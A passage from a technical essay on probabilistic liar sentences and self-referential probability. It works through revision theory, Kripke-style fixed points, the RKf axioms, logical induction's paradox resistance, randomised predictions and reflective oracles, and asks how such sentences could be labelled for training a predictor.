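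If we start by guessing that nothing is true, Tr¹δ is false at stage 0, so δ is true there. At stage 1, Tr¹δ is true but Tr²δ is still false, so δ is true again. At every finite stage some longer claim is still false, so P(δ) = 1. But each Trⁿδ is false only at the first n stages, so for every n the probability that one of the first n claims is false is 0, even though the probability that some claim is false is 1.

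A better choice of limit would not help. Suppose that P satisfies the convention and the Gaifman condition. Suppose also that, with probability 1, a conjunction is true exactly when both its parts are. This second assumption holds at every stage after stage 0.

1. The conjunction of Tr¹δ, …, Trⁿδ has the same probability as the conjunction of δ, Tr¹δ, …, Trⁿ⁻¹δ, because it amounts to the claim that the latter is true.
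2. As n grows, the probability of the conjunction of Tr¹δ, …, Trⁿδ approaches the probability that all the truth claims hold, which is P(not δ). The probability of the other conjunction approaches P(δ and not δ), which is 0. So P(not δ) = 0.
3. Then P(δ) = 1, and by the convention every Trⁿδ has probability 1. By the Gaifman condition, the probability that they all hold is 1 as well. But that is P(not δ), which we have just shown to be 0.

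Reflective functions fail the condition too, as Campbell-Moore points out, because of the sentence G that is equivalent to "Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1".

The Gaifman condition carries correct values from simple sentences to those with more and more quantifiers. A function that satisfies it and gets simple numerical equations right must therefore give 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. No formula of arithmetic can describe such a function, because the formula would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem forbids. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) derives this impossibility for a well-known framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, who avoided it by requiring a formula only for the values on elementary empirical sentences. Arithmetic can describe every computable function, so no computable truth predictor can satisfy the condition on all of arithmetic, with or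 without Leitgeb's restriction to finite additivity.

### Longer sequences, and revised probabilities

Using only finite stages also gives some ordinary truths too low a probability. The sentence "for every n, Trⁿ(0 = 0)" should get probability 1, but if we start by guessing that nothing is true, it is false at every finite stage and gets 0. Campbell-Moore and colleagues therefore add a stage ω after the finite stages, whose guess includes every sentence that is true at every finite stage from some point on, and continue from there. The example sentence is true at stage ω and every later stage. Since counting no longer gives a frequency over infinitely many stages, they take finite samples of stages and assign a sentence the frequency that "enough" of the samples approximate. An ultrafilter defines "enough" by classifying each collection of samples as large or small. The probabilities depend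 on which ultrafilter we choose.

They call the result a semantic probability, a kind of truth value for paradoxical sentences, and distinguish it from a degree of belief. They suggest that a rational person's degrees of belief might be weighted averages of semantic probabilities. On this view, someone who knew that the semantic probability of λ is 1/2 should believe λ to degree 1/2.

Revision also works for a probability predicate. In one version in her thesis, Campbell-Moore bases a sentence's probability at each stage on the fraction of earlier stages at which it was true. Let L be the probabilistic liar with threshold 0.3, and let its probability at stage 0 be 0. L is then true at stage 0. At stages 1, 2 and 3 the fractions are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so L is false. L is true again at stage 4, when the fraction is 1/4, and next at stage 7, when it is 2/7. The fraction approaches 0.3, which is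 also the probability that every reflective function gives L. This approach keeps classical logic and the usual laws of probability. But it produces an endless sequence of interpretations, and Campbell-Moore considers it problematic to pick any one of them as correct.

### Kripke's construction and ranges of probability

In the revision theory, every sentence has a value at every stage, and the value may change. In Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, by contrast, no sentence has a value at the start. A sentence gets one only when the values already assigned are enough to determine it, and it then keeps that value. "0 = 0" gets its value first, "'0 = 0' is true" gets one a stage later, and the liar sentence never gets one. Since values are only added, the process eventually reaches a fixed point, which is an assignment of values that another stage would not change.

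Campbell-Moore extends the construction to probability by using several possible worlds. Each world has weights for how probable a person in that world considers each world to be. In her example, an urn holds 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws a ball and tells the person only whether it is yellow. If it is blue or red, the person gives the blue and red worlds weight 1/2 each. "The ball is blue" gets a value in each world at the first stage. "The probability that the ball is blue is at least 1/2" gets its value at the second stage, true in the blue and red worlds and false in the yellow one. Claims about the probability of that claim get their values at the next stage.

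The sentence L is equivalent to "the probability of L is below 0.3". At each stage we look at the values from the stage before.

- L becomes true if the worlds where L is already false weigh more than 0.7 in total. The worlds where it could still turn out true then weigh less than 0.3.
- L becomes false if the worlds where L is already true weigh at least 0.3.

At the start L has no value in any world, so both weights are 0. Neither 0 > 0.7 nor 0 ≥ 0.3 holds, so L still has no value after the first stage. Every later stage starts from the same two weights and ends the same way. The lowest probability L could have is 0, the weight of the worlds where it is true. The highest is 1, which is 1 minus the weight of the worlds where it is false. L therefore gets the whole range from 0 to 1, whatever its threshold.

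Other sentences have narrower ranges. If the ball is equally likely to be blue or red, "the ball is blue or L" is true in the blue world, because its first part is true, and has no value in the red world, so its probability ranges from 1/2 to 1. "0 = 0 or L" contains L but is true in every world, so it has probability 1.

The truth-teller also gets the range from 0 to 1 if we start with no truth values. If we instead start with it true in every world, it stays true and has probability 1. Starting with it false in every world gives probability 0. So the construction has several fixed points, and the smallest one leaves the truth-teller without a truth value.

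The weights on worlds can be countably additive without further concessions, and both ends of every range then satisfy the Gaifman condition. McGee's sentence δ simply gets no value.

The drawback is that some laws of classical logic lose their usual probabilities. Since neither L nor its negation has a truth value, "L or not L" has none either, so its lowest probability is 0 and the highest probability of "L and not L" is 1. In her thesis, Campbell-Moore also studies a variant that counts a sentence as true if it is true under every admissible way of completing the interpretation. "L or not L" then gets probability 1, and a person's state of belief is a set of coherent probability functions instead of a single one.

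### Why introspection needs a truth predicate

An introspective person is certain of her own probabilities. The obvious way to write this is with two principles:

- if the probability of φ is at least a, then it has probability 1 that the probability of φ is at least a;
- if the probability of φ is not at least a, then it has probability 1 that the probability of φ is not at least a.

These principles are jointly inconsistent with coherence, which is one of Caie's reasons for giving up coherence. Campbell-Moore instead attributes the inconsistency to how the principles are worded. Following a proposal by Johannes Stern about necessity, she holds that the truth predicate should be used to move between a sentence and a claim about that sentence. She therefore rewrites the second principle to say that if it is *true* that the probability of φ is not at least a, then that claim has probability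 1. She rewrites the first in the same way.

The extra word matters because of the last step of Campbell-Moore's construction. The final model is classical, so every sentence must be either true or false in it. She therefore counts "the probability of φ is at least a" as false in the final model whenever the evaluation gave it no value. This makes "the probability of L is not at least 0.3" true there. But the evaluation gave this sentence no value in any world, and its probability ranges from 0 to 1, which violates the second principle in its original wording. The revised principle applies only if the evaluation itself made the claim true, so it does not apply here.

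Both revised principles hold for all sentences if each world assigns all its weight to worlds with the same weights as its own. This is the usual way to model an introspective person. The first principle holds even without the truth predicate. We could therefore restrict introspection to positive claims of that kind, but Campbell-Moore rejects this remedy as unsystematic.

She also gives axioms for her theory and proves that they capture it completely if we add the ω-rule. This rule lets us conclude that every number has a property once we have proved it for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on. A proof may then have infinitely many premises, so no computer can check it.

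### Axioms for type-free probability

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, start from axioms, without stages or worlds. A probability predicate is type-free if it applies to sentences that contain it. Their basic system, RKf, has these rules:

- The usual axioms for whole and rational numbers hold, including induction for formulas that contain Pr. The theorem about reflective functions covered induction only for formulas without it.
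- Pr gives each sentence at most one value, between 0 and 1.
- A purely mathematical sentence has probability 1 if and only if it holds.
- Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) − Pr(A and B), and Pr(A or B) is at least as large as Pr(A) and Pr(B).
- Pr(not A) = 1 − Pr(A).
- Necessitation: from a proof of A, infer Pr(A) = 1.

Necessitation is the powerful rule, because it also applies to theorems about Pr itself. It is inconsistent with factivity, the principle that whatever has probability 1 is so. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the corresponding paradox in 1960. Factivity looks undeniable for truth but is easier to give up for probability, since a person can be certain of something false, and RKf omits it.

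RKf becomes inconsistent if we add the axiom that if φ has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that φ has probability 1. This axiom seems modest, since it concerns only sentences of which a person is already certain. The contradiction can be derived using a sentence λ, here equivalent to "Pr(⌜λ⌝) is not 1".

1. By the equivalence, RKf proves "if Pr(⌜λ⌝) = 1, then not λ". By necessitation this conditional has probability 1.
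2. If a conditional and its first part both have probability 1, so does its second part. So if "Pr(⌜λ⌝) = 1" has probability 1, then "not λ" has probability 1.
3. Suppose Pr(⌜λ⌝) = 1. By the new principle, "Pr(⌜λ⌝) = 1" has probability 1, and by step 2 so does "not λ". Then Pr(⌜λ⌝) = 0, which contradicts the supposition. We have proved that Pr(⌜λ⌝) is not 1.
4. This result is equivalent to λ, so we have also proved λ. By necessitation Pr(⌜λ⌝) = 1, which contradicts step 3.

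Step 4 applies necessitation to a sentence that we proved using the new principle, which is legitimate only if the principle is an axiom. The proof therefore rules out a theory that includes the principle as an axiom, but not a probability function that satisfies the principle for every φ.

The same distinction applies to the weakened reflection principle of the previous section, which a reflective function satisfies but a theory with necessitation cannot adopt. One consequence of the principle is that if Pr(⌜φ⌝) is below 1, then the statement that Pr(⌜φ⌝) is below 1 has probability 1. Cieśliński and colleagues show that this consequence cannot be an axiom of RKf either.

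RKf also cannot prove in general that its theorems have probability 1, although by necessitation it proves this of each theorem individually. Let S be RKf or a consistent extension with the same rule, and suppose S proved the general statement "whatever S proves has probability 1". Let φ be equivalent to "S proves φ, but φ does not have probability 1". The general statement refutes φ, so by necessitation φ has probability 0. From this and the general statement, S can prove that it does not prove φ. A theory that proves some sentence to be unprovable in itself also proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent theory of this kind can do.

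Adding the rule that the probability of φ, given that φ has probability a, is a also makes RKf inconsistent. Van Fraassen thought this rule uncontroversial. He also defended a version for later times, on which one's probability for φ now, given that one's later probability for φ will be a, should be a. In RKf, someone who follows that version and whose probabilities will not change cannot be certain that they will not change. We can, however, safely add the converse of the principle refuted above: if it has probability 1 that φ has probability 1, then φ has probability 1.

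RKf does not determine the probability of the liar sentence λ. Its consistency proof translates "has probability 1" as "is true". The proof collects the sentences that stay true from some finite stage of the revision theory onward, then extends this collection to a complete one in any consistent way. Since λ never settles, the extension can include either λ or its negation. If it includes λ, then λ has probability 1 and is false, and if it includes the negation, λ has probability 0 and is true. The axioms allow both cases, and the squared loss is 1 in each.

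With countable additivity added, the system stays consistent and its purely mathematical theorems are true, but it is ω-inconsistent by McGee's argument. Cieśliński and colleagues consider this almost as bad as full inconsistency and recommend RKf, whose theorems can all be true of the ordinary numbers.

### From probabilities to labels

| | Leitgeb | Campbell-Moore | Cieśliński and colleagues, RKf |
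|---|---|---|---|
| Number or range | a single number | a range for some sentences | a single number |
| Probability of the liar | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | left open |
| Additivity | finite | countable, if the weights on worlds are | finite |
| Claims about its own values | none; the predicate is for truth | introspection, stated with a truth predicate | every theorem provably has probability 1, but introspection is inconsistent as an axiom |
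| Label for the liar | 1/2, as an average over stages | none | 0 or 1, once Pr has been interpreted |

λ is either true or false at each stage, so Leitgeb's 1/2 is not strictly a label. A trainer could use it as a target for the truth liar, whose truth predicate no program computes. But 1/2 would be the wrong label for a probabilistic liar about an actual predictor. If the predictor outputs 1/2 for its liar with threshold 0.3, that sentence is false and its label is 0.

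Campbell-Moore's final classical model gives L a truth value, but a trainer should not use it, because it depends on how L is worded. "The probability of L is below 0.3" is false by default in the model, so L is false. A liar built from "the probability is not at least 0.3" is true by default. The two wordings are equivalent for a predictor that returns a single number, so both liars must get the same label after the same answer. A missing value is more faithfully read as meaning that the sentence has no label, which fits Bowen's advice to suspend judgment.

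Cieśliński and colleagues raise a similar possibility for their own axioms, which is to assign probabilities only to grounded sentences, those whose values trace back to facts that do not involve probability. The remaining sentences would have no probability, just as some sets have no size in measure theory. They leave open how far this would restore countable additivity.

A trainer who adopted that policy could not pick out the grounded sentences by their form. Kripke warned that no intrinsic feature separates paradoxical sentences from ordinary ones. For example, the last sentence on the list of eleven is about how many of the predictor's ratings are above 0.5. Kripke's method gives that sentence a value unless the predictor rates exactly five of the other ten above 0.5.

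## Logical induction and the liar sentence

Every reflective function gives the liar with threshold c the probability c, but no program can compute such a function. *Logical Induction* describes a program that approaches the same answer. It assigns probabilities to sentences and revises them every day, forever. Each day has a liar sentence about that day's probabilities, and the program's probabilities for these sentences converge to c. It achieves this by treating probabilities as prices and setting them so that no efficient trader can make unlimited money.

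### Prices, traders and a slow theorem prover

We write Pₙ(φ) for the probability of φ on day n, which is also the price of a share in φ. A share pays 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. Traders can buy or sell shares at the day's price.

A theorem prover runs in the background and settles the bets. By day n it has produced a finite list of theorems, and the list only grows. For example, the list for day n might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Most theorems appear on the list long after traders first bet on them.

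A trader is a program that submits a strategy each day. The strategy states how many shares of each sentence the trader will buy or sell, as a function of the prices up to and including that day. The trader is efficient if the time it takes to write down its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

We value a trader's holdings on day n under every assignment of truth values that is consistent, by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", with the theorems listed so far. The trader exploits the market if these valuations, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

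Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 20, the trader has risked at most 10 dollars. From then on, every share it buys for 0.5 is certain to be worth 1, so its gains grow without limit and it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that the theory never decides. Suppose it buys ten shares of φ at 0.2 and ten of ψ at 0.3, for 5 dollars in all. If "φ or ψ" later appears on the list, the shares together are worth at least 10 dollars, even if neither φ nor ψ is ever proved.

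A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader can exploit it. This criterion is weaker than the usual betting argument for coherence, under which prices are irrational if they allow any sure loss. A bookmaker who knows one theorem that the market has missed can show the market to be irrational by that standard. A logical inductor can lose some money to such a bookmaker, but no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from it at limited risk.

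The criterion also forces prices to reflect patterns before the theorems are proved. Suppose an efficient program outputs one theorem φₙ per day, and the proofs are very long. If Pₙ(φₙ) were below 0.9 on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a share on one such day, wait for the proof, make a profit of at least 0.1, and repeat. The same argument works for any threshold below 1, so Pₙ(φₙ) must converge to 1, however long the proofs are.

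### Why traders must respond continuously

A share in a day's liar sentence with threshold 0.5 is worth 1 if that day's price is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A trader can therefore buy a share when the price is below 0.5 and sell one when it isn't. An early draft of *Logical Induction* points out that no price is stable against this strategy, because the trader buys or sells at every price and profits each time.

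The criterion therefore allows only strategies that are continuous in the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must trade nothing at some price in between. For example, it could buy one share below 0.49, sell one above 0.51, and vary the amount linearly between those prices, so it trades nothing at 0.5. We can think of such a trader as using prices with only finite precision, since a small enough change in price barely affects its trades.

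The algorithm receives the trader's strategy before it sets the day's prices, and it uses the strategy to adjust them. If v is a candidate price for a sentence and T(v) is the number of shares that the trader would buy at that price (negative if it sells), the adjusted price is

v + T(v), raised to 0 if it is negative and lowered to 1 if it exceeds 1.

For the trader that jumps at 0.5, the adjustment moves every price below 0.5 to 1 and every other price to 0, so there is no fixed point. For the gradual trader, it moves 0.495 to 0.995, because the trader would buy half a share at that price, but it leaves 0.5 unchanged. With several sentences, the trades in one may depend on the prices of all the others, and the adjustment acts on the whole list of prices at once. The adjustment is continuous because the trading strategy is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. Reflective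 functions needed Kakutani's theorem because their map jumps at the liar's threshold.

At a fixed point, the trader buys a sentence only at a price of 1 and sells one only at a price of 0. Neither trade can make a profit, whether the sentence is true or false. The algorithm can therefore price the liar sentence without first working out whether it is true.

Some fixed points are not fractions, so the algorithm searches for fractions close enough to a fixed point that the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, and less than 1 dollar over all days.

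The criterion covers infinitely many efficient traders, which the algorithm combines into one. It lists all efficient traders and adds one more to the combination each day. It includes copies of each trader with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars and so on, and scales down a copy's trades when they could lose more than its budget. The copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, which limits the combined losses of all copies to 2 dollars. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combination could too. But the combination never gains more than 1 dollar, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

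### Prices for claims about prices

The market's prices are the output of a program, so arithmetic can express claims about them. Let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be sentences that an efficient program can write down, and consider the claim "the price of φₙ on day n is between 0.6 and 0.8". The self-knowledge theorem in *Logical Induction* concerns the price of this claim on the same day n. For any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to 0, there are errors εₙ that also shrink to 0, such that

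- if Pₙ(φₙ) is between 0.6 + δₙ and 0.8 − δₙ, the claim's price is above 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is below 0.6 − δₙ or above 0.8 + δₙ, the claim's price is below εₙ.

The same holds for other intervals, including ones that change from day to day. The theorem gives no guarantee when Pₙ(φₙ) is within δₙ of an endpoint. The weaker reflection principle has a similar gap, since it gives probability 1 to a true statement about an open interval but does not apply when the probability is exactly at an endpoint. But a reflective function satisfies its principle for each sentence separately, while the self-knowledge theorem is about a sequence and allows errors every day, as long as they shrink.

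### The liar's price converges to its threshold

Let c be a fraction strictly between 0 and 1, and for each n let Lₙ be a sentence equivalent to "the price of Lₙ on day n is below c". The diagonal lemma provides these sentences, and an efficient program can list them in order. The paradox resistance theorem states that the price Pₙ(Lₙ) converges to c.

To see why, suppose first that, for some positive ε, the price Pₙ(Lₙ) is below c − ε on infinitely many days. A trader can then profit as follows.

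1. On day n it buys one share of Lₙ if the price is at least 1/n below c. If the price is closer to c than that, but still below it, the trader buys a proportional part of a share. At c and above it buys nothing. This strategy is continuous.
2. Whenever the trader buys anything, the price is below c, so Lₙ is true. The trader pays less than c per share, and each share will be worth 1.
3. The theorem prover will eventually list Lₙ, because Lₙ is a true statement about a finite computation. Until then the trader limits itself to one unsettled share in total, so it never risks more than 1 dollar.
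4. Once n is larger than 1/ε, every day with a price below c − ε is an opportunity to buy up to a full share. There are infinitely many such days, and each full share brings in more than 1 − c. The trader's gains are unlimited, so it exploits the market.

If the price is instead above c + ε on infinitely many days, a trader sells whenever the price is above c. Each sentence it sells is false, so it receives more than c per share and eventually pays nothing. This trader exploits the market too. Neither trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the price converges to c.

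*Logical Induction* derives the theorem from the more general result that prices approximately obey any efficiently computable linear equation that holds in every consistent assignment of truth values. The amount the first trader buys, multiplied by 1 minus the truth value of Lₙ, is always 0. The same amount multiplied by 1 − Pₙ(Lₙ) must therefore converge to 0, which is impossible if the price keeps falling below c − ε.

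We can make the trader more sensitive by having it buy a full share whenever the price is at least 2⁻ⁿ below c. The number 2⁻ⁿ takes only about n digits to write down. The argument still works, so from some day onwards the price must be within 2⁻ⁿ of c.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier sentences A and B, where A says that B's probability is below 0.5 and B says that A's probability is above 0.5. Let Aₙ and Bₙ be the versions about day n. If the price of Bₙ were well below 0.5 on infinitely many days, Aₙ would be true on those days and its price would approach 1. Then Bₙ would be true and its price would approach 1, which contradicts the assumption. The other cases are similar, so both prices converge to 0.5.

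For the truth-teller with threshold c, the argument does not determine a single price. A price above c makes the sentence true, so the price must be near 1, and a price below c makes it false, so the price must be near 0. The price can also stay very close to c, where traders with limited precision cannot tell which side it is on. In the long run, each day's truth-teller therefore has a price near 0, c or 1, the same three values that a reflective function can give.

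### What the labels look like

A trainer can label Lₙ by running the algorithm up to day n. The market's price for Lₙ also moves to the correct label, because the theorem prover eventually proves or refutes Lₙ. The price of L₁₀₀₀ may be near c on day 1,000, but it converges to 0 or 1 afterwards.

The prices are eventually within 2⁻ⁿ of c, so the label depends on digits far beyond the first few decimal places. *Logical Induction* describes a sentence with threshold 0.8 as looking 80% likely to be true to any efficient inspection. The paper's theorem about long-run averages guarantees only that the difference between the average price and the fraction of true sentences returns arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. Since the prices converge to c, the fraction of true liar sentences also returns arbitrarily close to c infinitely often. The theorem does not exclude large swings in between,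 so it does not guarantee that the fraction settles at c.

Such swings can occur in some sequences. The paper describes sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where every sentence in a group is true if and only if a certain very late digit of π is even. Anyone who cannot predict these digits should give each sentence probability 1/2. But each group is much larger than all the earlier ones together, so a single digit moves the overall fraction of true sentences close to 0 or 1. The theorem does not rule out similar runs of equal labels for the liar sentences.

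For a suitably sparse selection of days, the fraction of true sentences among the liars does converge to c. This follows from another theorem in *Logical Induction*, which covers cases where there is enough time to learn whether each chosen sentence is true before assigning a probability to the next. The paper does not apply this theorem to the liar, but we can meet its conditions by choosing days d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, each late enough that a program could by then have computed the label of the previous chosen liar.

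These labels differ from the ones that a predictor gets by minimising its loss. For liars with threshold 0.3, that predictor always answers 0.3, which makes every label 0. A logical inductor cannot settle on this policy, because a trader could sell a share every day at 0.3 and never have to pay out. Its prices must fall slightly below 0.3 often enough to make such selling unprofitable. When 30% of the labels are 1 and the prices are close to 0.3, the average loss is about

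0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.

| Threshold c | Lowest possible loss | Logical inductor's loss when a fraction c of the labels are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | just above 0.04 | 0.16 |

On the liar sentences, a logical inductor is calibrated, at least on suitable days, but its loss is higher than necessary unless the threshold is 0.5. This is because traders bet on the label that the actual price produces, and none of them is paid for the label that a different price would have produced.

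### Liars about a later day

A liar sentence can also refer to a future price. Let Mₙ be equivalent to "the price of Mₙ on day 2n is below 0.5". On day 2n, traders push its price towards 0.5, as they do for Lₙ. *Logical Induction* proves that a sentence's price today is approximately what the market now expects its price to be at a later date, so the price of Mₙ is already near 0.5 on day n.

But a reasoner that knows its later probability for such a sentence exactly should not defer to it, and a logical inductor does not. For every n, the theory can refute "Mₙ is true and its price on day 2n is at least 0.5", so the price of this combined sentence on day n converges to 0. The market should therefore give Mₙ a probability near 0 given a later price of exactly 0.5, but about 0.5 given only that the later price is extremely close to 0.5.

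The paper's self-trust theorem is worded to allow for both answers. Roughly, it states that the market's present probability for a sentence, given that the market will later price it above some level, is at least that level. The theorem expresses this condition as a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later price passes the level. With a sharp condition, such as "the later price is above 0.5", the theorem would be false for liars such as Mₙ.

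### How far the guarantee reaches

Paradox resistance is a statement about the limit of a sequence, so it doesn't bound the price of any particular Lₙ. We could replace the prices on the first million days with arbitrary fractions and still have a logical inductor, because traders can gain only a limited amount from a million days of bad prices. The liars for those days would refer to the arbitrary prices, and the losses on them could be as large as 1.

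We also cannot calculate in general how long convergence takes. Suppose a program could compute, for any provable sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of 1. We could then decide whether an arbitrary sentence is provable by running two searches side by side. One would look for a proof, and the other for a day on which the price is further from 1 than the program's bound for provable sentences. One of the two would always succeed, but no program can decide provability in arithmetic. This result concerns provable sentences in general. For the liar, the price of Lₙ is eventually within 2⁻ⁿ of c, but the paper doesn't estimate how long this takes.

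The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To set one day's prices, it tries one list of fractions after another and checks how much the combined trader could gain under every assignment of truth values to the sentences being traded. With 100 sentences, each list has 2¹⁰⁰ assignments to check. "Logical Induction" describes the result as theoretically interesting but impractical, and uses definitions chosen for clear proofs rather than a fast program.

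### A liar about the limiting price

The price of every sentence converges over time. If a price kept moving between, say, 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices, written P∞(φ), form a coherent probability function. They are also what Garrabrant and colleagues call non-dogmatic, meaning that P∞(φ) is 1 only if the theory proves φ, and 0 only if the theory refutes φ.

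One example is the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent." A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic assigns prices approaching 1 to claims that longer and longer searches will find no contradiction. But the limiting price of the general statement, which no search of any length can settle, is below 1 because Peano arithmetic cannot prove it.

Let L∞ be equivalent to "the limiting price of L∞ is below c". Arithmetic can express this as "there is a fraction q below c, and a day after which the price of L∞ never exceeds q". Suppose all the theorems of the underlying theory are true.

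1. If the theory proved L∞, its limiting price would be 1. This is not below c, so L∞ would be a false theorem.
2. If the theory refuted L∞, its limiting price would be 0. This is below c, so the theory would have refuted a true sentence.
3. So the theory neither proves nor refutes L∞, and by non-dogmatism its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1.

L∞ still has a correct label, because the limiting price is a definite number. L∞ is true if that number is below c and false otherwise. Unlike the label of Lₙ, this label does not follow from any finite run of the algorithm, and the theorem prover will never output it.

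The proof of paradox resistance does not extend to L∞. Suppose that c is 0.3 and the price of L∞ settles at 0.2. Then L∞ is true, but a trader who buys at 0.2 never gets paid, because some assignments of truth values that fit all the listed theorems make L∞ false and its shares worthless. If the trader keeps buying, its possible losses have no limit, so it does not exploit the market. The proof therefore rules out a persistent price of 0.2 for the daily liars but not a limiting price of 0.2 for L∞. Neither paradox resistance nor non-dogmatism forces the limiting price to equal c.

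The limiting prices do not form a reflective function if "Pr" stands for the limiting price. Let G∞ be equivalent to "the limiting price of G∞ is below 1". If the theory proved G∞, the limiting price of G∞ would be 1, and G∞ would be false. So the theory does not prove G∞, and by non-dogmatism its limiting price is below 1. G∞ is therefore true, but a reflective function would have to give it probability 1. The proof that reflective functions exist does not apply because it requires a theory that leaves the meaning of Pr open. A particular algorithm defines the limiting price, and the theory already has axioms about the numbers and operations in that definition.

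We can still guess the label of L∞ each day by answering 1 if the current price is below c and 0 otherwise. If the limiting price differs from c, the guess changes only finitely many times and ends up correct, although no finite list of prices shows that the last change has happened. If the limiting price is exactly c, L∞ is false, but the guess may keep changing forever.

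## Randomised predictions

A logical inductor keeps its price for each day's liar very close to the threshold, and the label depends on the price's last digits. A predictor can also choose its answer at random. If its liar has threshold 0.3, for example, it can answer 0.299 with probability 0.3 and 0.3 with probability 0.7. Whether this helps depends on what determines the label.

### When a coin flip helps

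If the label depends on the answer actually given, the coin flip doesn't help. An answer of 0.299 makes the sentence true and 0.3 makes it false, so anyone who sees the answer knows the label. The average squared loss is 0.3 × 0.701² + 0.7 × 0.3², or about 0.21. Always answering 0.3 gives a loss of 0.09, and no mixture can do better, because every possible answer has at least that loss.

Now suppose the trainer takes the label from a second, independent run of the predictor on the same sentence. The label is 1 if the second answer is below 0.3, which has probability 0.3 whatever the first answer was. An answer of 0.3 therefore exactly matches the chance of label 1, and 0.299 almost matches it. The average loss is still about 0.21, and a predictor that always answered 0.3 would still do better. But the coin flip provides an accurate probability, which no deterministic predictor can give here.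 A deterministic predictor's answer is either always or never below the threshold, so the label is certain, whereas a randomising predictor's answer can be below it with any probability from 0 to 1, including the values the response function skips where it jumps.

A coin flip can also help when an opponent chooses the label before the coin lands, even if the opponent knows the probability of each answer. The predictor may be wrong about any one sentence but can stay calibrated over many.

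Randomising may not help if the label still jumps as the distribution of answers changes. An example is the sentence "the predictor's average answer to this sentence is below 0.3", where the average is over the possible draws. The limits on the expected loss are the same as for the ordinary liar, so randomising does not improve on a plain answer of 0.3.

The coin flip must also be one whose result the sentence cannot specify. Many programs calculate their "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed. With a fixed seed, such a program is deterministic, so the diagonal lemma provides a liar sentence about the exact answer the program will give.

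### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, use independent runs to let programs query an oracle about themselves. An oracle is a device that answers a program's queries and need not be a program. For example, a halting oracle answers whether a given ordinary program ever halts. It cannot answer this in general for programs that use the oracle, so those need a second oracle, and so on, much as Tarski's remedy needs one metalanguage after another. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that a reflective oracle replaces this hierarchy by answering queries about programs that use the same oracle.

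A question consists of a program M and a fraction p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. M may flip coins and consult the oracle. Suppose first that M always halts and outputs 0 or 1, and let m be the probability that it outputs 1. The oracle is reflective if, for every such question,

- it answers yes whenever m > p;
- it answers no whenever m < p;
- it answers yes or no, with any probabilities, when m = p.

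Each call to the oracle is a fresh, independent draw, even if the question is the same.

Let M be a program that queries the oracle about itself with p = 0.5 and does the opposite, outputting 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A program can contain a description of its own code, by a construction like the one in the diagonal lemma. Let a be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so m = 1 − a.

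1. If m were above 0.5, the oracle would always say yes, and M would always output 0. Then m would be 0.
2. If m were below 0.5, the oracle would always say no, and M would always output 1. Then m would be 1.
3. So m is 0.5, and the oracle says yes half the time.

With p = 0.3, the same steps give m = 0.3 and a = 0.7, so the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and the oracle returns yes with probability 0.7. If yes means "at least 0.3" and no means "at most 0.3", both answers are true, because m is exactly 0.3.

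The oracle must draw its answer independently for each caller. If it drew one answer and repeated it to everyone, a person who asked the question would hear yes whenever M was about to output 0 and no whenever it was about to output 1. The label would again depend on the answer actually given.

A program that outputs 1 when the oracle answers yes and 0 when it answers no is the counterpart of the truth-teller. Its probability of outputting 1 can be 0, p or 1, the same three values as for a reflective probability function. Different reflective oracles can give different values.

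A program can use the oracle to estimate m to any precision. If m = 0.3, a query with p = 0.5 returns no, 0.25 returns yes and 0.375 returns no, with each answer halving the range. But the program cannot establish that m is exactly 0.3. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) identifies this limit as what blocks the diagonal argument. A program that output 1 if m < 0.3 and 0 otherwise would be a contradiction, but no program with access to the oracle can carry out that test.

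### The existence proof

The proof resembles the one for reflective probability functions, which Christiano also coauthored. It treats the oracle's behaviour and the programs' behaviour as unknowns and looks for values that are consistent with each other.

1. Write query(M, p) for the probability that the oracle says yes to the question (M, p), and eval(M) for the probability that M outputs 1. A candidate solution assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every question and every program. The set of all candidates is convex and compact.
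2. From a given candidate, compute which revised candidates are allowed. The revised query(M, p) must be 1 if eval(M) > p and 0 if eval(M) < p. If eval(M) = p, it can be anything from 0 to 1.
3. The revised eval(M) comes from M's first step. If M halts at once with output 0 or 1, the value is that output. If M makes an ordinary step, the value is eval of the program that remains. If M flips a coin or calls the oracle, the value is the average over the possible continuations, weighted by the coin's or the oracle's probabilities.
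4. As in the earlier proof, the map from candidates to allowed revisions meets the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, so some candidate is among its own revisions.
5. By induction on the number of steps, this candidate's eval(M) is the true probability for every program that halts, and its query describes a reflective oracle.

For the self-opposing program with p = 0.3, step 3 requires eval to be 1 minus query, and step 2 requires query to jump from 0 to 1 as eval passes 0.3. Only eval = 0.3 and query = 0.7 meet both conditions.

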